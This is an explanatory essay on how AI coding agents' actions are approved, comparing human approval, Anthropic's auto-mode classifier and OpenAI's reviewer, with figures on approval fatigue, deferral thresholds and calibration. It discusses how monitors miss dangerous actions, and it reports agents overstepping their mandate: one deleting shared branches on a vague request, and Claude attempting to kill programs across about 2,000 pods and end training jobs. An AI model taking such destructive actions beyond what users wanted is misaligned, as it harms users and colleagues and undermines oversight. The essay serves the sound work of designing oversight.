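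Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many users had already stopped approving each step. CFA UK, summarising Anthropic's research, reports that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, though experienced users also interrupted it more often.

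### How often each approver is wrong

The best evidence on human approval comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The table compares their results with those of the automated approvers.

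| Approver | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 86.4% | not given |
| Claude's classifier, on the same commands | 11% | not given |
| Claude's classifier, on Anthropic's own work | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Codex's reviewing agent | 9.7% of synthetic cases | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The testers added almost nothing to the classifier's protection. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands and the testers blocked 143, all but six of which the classifier also blocked. If both had checked every command, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

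Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence because users choose their own mode, possibly according to the task.

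The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of those cases were included because an employee refused the action, so they can't be used to measure how many such actions people miss. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

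The classifier's longer second check makes it block fewer actions, both harmless and dangerous. The quick first check alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones, while the two checks together block 0.4% and miss 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented rate), adding the second check prevents about 810 false alarms per 10,000 actions and lets one more dangerous action through. This is worthwhile if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 false alarms. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, so the second check makes sense when the danger is a deleted scratch file, but perhaps not when it is a deleted customer database.

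An outside test found a smaller benefit from auto mode. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for an agent that needed no approval. The researchers used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's models. The two agents also ran in different software.

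The classifier judges a command by its text, which is a weakness because the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Wu and colleagues therefore built an approver that first runs the command in a sandbox, looks at what changed, and undoes the changes if it blocks the command. Harm fell to 6.7% of tasks. In a separate test with pairs of identical commands, one harmful and one safe, this approver blocked 1.0% of the safe ones, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. Its median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the extra evidence, and the sandbox added half a second or more. But changes can be undone only inside the sandbox, so the researchers had to turn off network access.

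Vague instructions may be even harder to handle. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of a stress test, reports that auto mode allowed 81% of actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of acceptable ones. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests, so these rates shouldn't be taken as typical.

### Why frequent requests weaken human checking

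Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but it helps explain how carelessness develops. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves everything without reading is right 99.9% of the time and finishes sooner. In the tester experiment, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

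*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives several reasons for this "approval fatigue". The user wants to finish the task but is also supposed to check it for safety. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. People also tend to accept suggestions they are shown, especially when they are overloaded. Over months, they may lose the skills needed to recognise mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills fresh. Much of the evidence for these effects comes from older kinds of automation, but the tester results fit it well.

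People do reject other kinds of request, including 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Plans come up less often than commands and describe something the user cares about. Many of these rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people are reading the plans.

Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python command, and a Python program can do almost anything, including deleting files or sending data. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Trębacz and colleagues found similar Python rules among a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI. In a post about its automatic code reviewer, OpenAI argues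 that people will bypass any safeguard that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome", and accepts slightly fewer detections in return for fewer false alarms.

Neither company's announcement reports how long people take to answer a request. If we assume ten seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would take two hours. At a minute each, which might be enough to understand a command, they would take 12 hours. Few users will spend that long, so they look only briefly at each request, and the agent still has to wait whenever they leave the desk. Approval of this kind is slower than a classifier and misses more.

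Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for an expert who actually reads each command, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a person in the loop may see too little, intervene too late or have no authority to stop the work.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests ways to test whether a reviewer is effective. A company can plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches, or have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't really checking its work.

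### Asking only when unsure

A person's attention goes further if the system asks only about the cases it is likely to get wrong. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, do this with two thresholds. Let p be the system's confidence that the answer is yes. The system answers yes by itself if p is above the upper threshold and no if it is below the lower one, and it defers everything in between to a person. If the confidence is accurate and the person is always right, reviewing a case prevents an average of

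min(p, 1 − p) errors

The expected number of errors per case is one half at 50% confidence and one twentieth at 95%. If the least confident cases are reviewed first, each extra review therefore brings less benefit than the one before.

In the main simulation, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 score of about 0.93. F1 combines missed hazards and false alarms into one number, with 1 as a perfect score. The simulation's settings imply a score of about 0.88 with no review. These figures imply about one error in every four cases among the first 20% reviewed, compared with about one in every eleven among the other 80%.

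Real reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer is wrong a share h of the time, the gain from each review falls to

min(p, 1 − p) − h

A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time would make the results worse whenever the system is more than 90% sure. Under these assumptions, sending more cases to a person can reduce safety as well as speed.

*Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) tested having AI models defer to a person on 500 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. It used reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and treated unusually long reasoning as a sign of doubt. With the model Qwen3, deferring 7.5% of problems cut the error rate on the rest from about 3% to 1%. In 1,000 problems, the 75 deferred would include about 19 of the model's 28 errors, whereas a random 75 would include about two. DeepSeek R1 improved less, with errors falling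 from about 6% to 4% at the same deferral rate and to 3% when a person took 20%. OpenAI's o3 didn't improve, because the length of its reasoning predicted its mistakes poorly.

They then put a faster model in front of the reasoning model. The faster model answers some problems itself and defers the most difficult ones straight to a person. The table gives the results for DeepSeek R1. The error rates are averages over deferral rates from 0% to 20%, and the times and costs are calculated from the percentage savings.

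| Problems handled without the reasoning model | Errors on problems not deferred | Seconds per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 90 | 7.9 cents |
| 50% | 7% | 66 | 5.1 cents |
| 60% | 9% | 57 | 4.3 cents |
| 75% | 15% | 41 | 2.8 cents |

The time saved is smaller than one might expect because the fast model handles the easy problems, and the ones left for the reasoning model take longer than average.

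These times also assume that the person answers instantly and perfectly. If an expert needed ten minutes per problem, deferring 7.5% of problems would add an average of 45 seconds per problem, more than the 60% arrangement saves. A queue, like the one that stranded Waymo's cars, would add more delay.

The quality of a system's confidence estimates can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and the researchers calculated how many answers a person would have to review for the system and reviewer together to be at least 76% reliable, assuming that reviewers were right 90% of the time.

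| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy working alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers a person must review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy on answers nobody reviews | 78% | 84% |

The last row is calculated from the others. GPT-5.4 needs a third more human work than Sonnet 5 and still ends up less reliable. Sonnet 5's confidence is also a better guide to its mistakes. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Sonnet 5 is more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

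The exact review rates depend partly on which confidence levels a system uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels, and the only policy that met the target was to send every answer to a person. Comparing systems at a single target can therefore be misleading, so Chatrath and colleagues recommend using a range of targets.

A system can also defer to a stronger AI model instead of a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which the fast model Jev made 75 errors and GPT-6 would have corrected 60 of them. Both models got the other 15 wrong, so deferring those cases would not have helped.

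### When an agent may act without approval

Ghanem proposes conditions for giving an agent more autonomy. Three of the main ones are that people can undo the action, that it can be checked independently of the agent, and that there is too little time for a competent person to review it. The agent may act under supervision if there is no time for review and the action is either reversible or independently checkable. It may act without supervision, even when there is time for review, if the action is quick to undo, does little harm when wrong, has an independent check and gives an attacker little chance to interfere.

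In one error from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic gives no figure for the damage, but deleting shared branches can destroy colleagues' unfinished work.

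| Condition | Did the deletion meet it? |
|---|---|
| Reversible | No, unless somebody still had a copy |
| Independent check | No, because only people on the project knew which branches they still needed |
| Too little time for review | No, because old branches can wait for days |

The deletion fails all three, so it should have needed approval. But a request that showed only the delete command might not have prevented it, because the testers seldom stopped dangerous commands. A list of the branches with the date each was last changed would have been much easier to check. The company could also keep deleted branches for 30 days, which would make the deletion reversible and remove much of the need for a reviewer.

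In a near miss at Anthropic that could have been more expensive, Claude tried to kill programs across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised AI chips. This action wasn't urgent or easy to undo either, but Anthropic reports that the classifier automatically flagged the commands before they ran.

Undoing an agent's actions is often not enough to recover from a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In most of the others, the mistake was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An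 independent reviewer that read this evidence might therefore have helped more than the ability to undo actions.

When similar models do the work and check it, it is hard to keep their errors independent. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its actions and a checker misses 10% of mistakes in general. If their errors are independent, 1% of actions are mistakes that get past the checker. If the checker misses half of this particular agent's mistakes because both models learned from similar data, the rate is 5%. Ghanem recommends measuring how much the errors overlap for each pair of models, since even models from different companies can share blind spots. Claude's classifier and Codex's reviewer each come from the same company as the agent they check. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, but this doesn't remove blind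 spots the two models share.

### Urgent work and work that is merely faster

Some computer security decisions can't wait for a person. If a server is sending stolen data to an attacker, the harm grows until somebody disconnects it. Suppose the server leaks 1,000 customer records a minute and an analyst needs ten minutes to investigate. If there is a 20% chance that the alarm is real, waiting leaks an average of 2,000 records, while disconnecting the server at once causes an average of eight minutes of needless downtime. Most companies would disconnect it, even though the alarm is probably false.

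Ghanem proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the system may take without waiting for approval. These actions must be reversible, such as an automatically expiring block on an internet address, and staff check a sample of them afterwards. Any other action needs approval, and if it can't wait for approval, the system may not take it.

Most coding work isn't urgent in this sense, although waiting for approval still wastes time. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews the results in the morning. An agent that stops for approval at 11 pm could sit idle all night, but the only harm would be a late result. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though the keenest users may have chosen it first. Gains like these are a good reason to let an agent continue with work that people can easily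 undo, but not to let it delete shared data without asking, since it can leave that step until morning and work on something else.

Some security repair work needs a person's approval, and some doesn't. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and repaired about two-thirds of those, with no human help. Testing software in isolation is fast and harmless, so it needs no approval even when it isn't urgent. Installing a repair on live systems can be urgent if attackers are already using the flaw, but a bad repair can take the service down. Ghanem would let an agent install a repair on a few machines first if the repair has passed automated tests and the system can undo it automatically. Without those safeguards, a person would have to approve it.
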